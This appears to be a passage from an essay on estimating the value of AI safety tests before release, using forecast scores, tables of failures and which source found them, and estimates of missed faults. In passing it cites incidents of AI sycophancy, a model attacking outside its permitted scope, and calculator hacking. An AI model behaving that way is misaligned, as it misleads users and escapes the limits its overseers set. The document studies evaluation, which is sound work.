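One way to estimate what a test is worth is to score forecasts. OpenAI already does this for deployment simulation by comparing predicted rates of misbehaviour with real ones, and others could do it for any test. Before a release, forecasters would give the probability of a serious failure within 90 days, once before seeing the test's results and once after. Suppose two of 20 releases later fail. A forecaster who gave every release a 10% chance of failure would have an average squared error of 0.09. If she changed her forecasts to 50% for the two failures and 5% for the others after seeing the test's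 results, her error would be about 0.03. The improvement would measure how much she learned from the test.

This works only for systems that the developer releases. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody will learn whether its public release would have caused serious harm. A record of releases alone can therefore reveal harmful systems that a test missed, but very few of the test's false alarms.

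A second kind of record would list every serious failure, which source found it first and which other sources could have found it. Five cases described earlier might look like this:

| Failure | Found first by | Could also have come from |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | Use by the public, through monitoring or complaints | A test for sycophancy before release |
| Waymo's cars passing school buses | Waymo's fleet monitoring, by its own account | Cameras on school buses |
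| Espionage with Claude Code | Anthropic's monitoring | Tests that split an attack into harmless-looking tasks |
| Security flaws in ChatGPT Agent | CAISI, after the public release | CAISI, with longer access before release |
| GPT-6 Astra's attacks outside its permitted scope | AISI's tests before release | Unclear, since OpenAI's own simulation found none |

Five well-known cases are far too few to show which source is better, and a public list will leave out failures that a developer found and fixed without publicity. But the table suggests that some failures found in use could have been found in other ways.

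The last column is the hardest to fill in fairly, because almost any fault looks easy to find once someone has described it. A better method is to give the old version of the system to testers who don't know about the fault and see whether they find it. OpenAI's retrospective audit for calculator hacking partly followed this method, although OpenAI already knew about the fault.

With enough cases, the overlap between sources also gives an estimate of how many faults both have missed. Suppose users found 20 faults in an old version, blind testers found 24, and 12 faults are on both lists. The testers found 12 of the users' 20 faults, or 60%. If they found the same share of all faults, there were about 40 in total. The two groups together found 32, so both missed about eight. That estimate is a minimum if the two groups tend to miss the same faults.

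The comparison must use the old version as it was released. If the developer had already fixed every fault its tests found, users could not have found those faults again, and the two sources would appear to overlap less than they do.

Someone has to plan for such a record before the release. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* recommends that developers decide what evidence to collect when they decide what claims they may later need to support, and consider how outsiders will be able to analyse that evidence. For this purpose, a developer would need to keep the old version, the date and source of each report, and the tests that found nothing.

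### Invented numbers and missing harms

Even with good records, the planner has to choose a prior probability of harm, and the value of a test can depend entirely on that choice. The outside test in the example has value only for people whose prior is between 4% and 60%. Someone who starts at 2% would release the system even after an alarm, and someone who starts at 70% would withhold it even after a pass, so the test could not settle a disagreement between them. If the system passed both the test and an independent trial, the second person's estimate would fall to about 18%, and they would agree to release it. The first person would need two alarms before agreeing to withhold it.

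People may also disagree about severity. If the loss from a harmful system were 10 instead of 3, the outside test alone would be worth only 0.03, because even a small chance of missing the harm would nearly cancel the benefit. Adding the independent trial would raise the value to 0.36. Someone who expects severe harm therefore has more reason to add a second source with different blind spots instead of relying on one good test.

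The calculation leaves out harms that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that the possible harms of frontier AI can't be fully listed, so probabilities lack a stable basis. It proposes systematically inventing detailed scenarios to lengthen the list. A planner could also add an entry for unlisted harms, based on how often earlier releases caused harms that nobody had predicted. Otherwise she will undervalue trials and open-ended research, because her estimate will omit their chance of revealing unexpected harms.

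Test results are also hard to translate into the probabilities used in the calculation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved the question of how far assessments of a model's capabilities can inform decisions about risk. Developers often don't publish enough to help. Kaur reviewed nine of their safety documents and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. Anthropic's document for Claude 2, for example, reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts, but the model had answered each prompt five times, so readers can't tell how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

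Selective reporting does more damage. Suppose a developer runs the outside test itself and publishes half of the alarms as passes. The published result would be worth about 0.13 to the planner instead of 0.45. If the developer hid seven alarms in ten, the published result would be worth nothing, even though the test would be as accurate as before. The planner might gain more by paying for an independent report of the existing test than by paying for a better test.

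Because many of the inputs are uncertain, the planner should vary them and see when her decision changes. Landolt and colleagues varied the cost of delaying a release to find the range in which the laboratory's choice was not obvious. In the planner's case, ignoring delay, the trial is worth adding to the test only if it catches more than about 18% of the harmful systems that the test misses. She doesn't need a more precise figure if she is confident that the trial would catch at least half of them. But if her estimates run from 5% to 40%, she should find out more about what the test misses before she pays for the trial.
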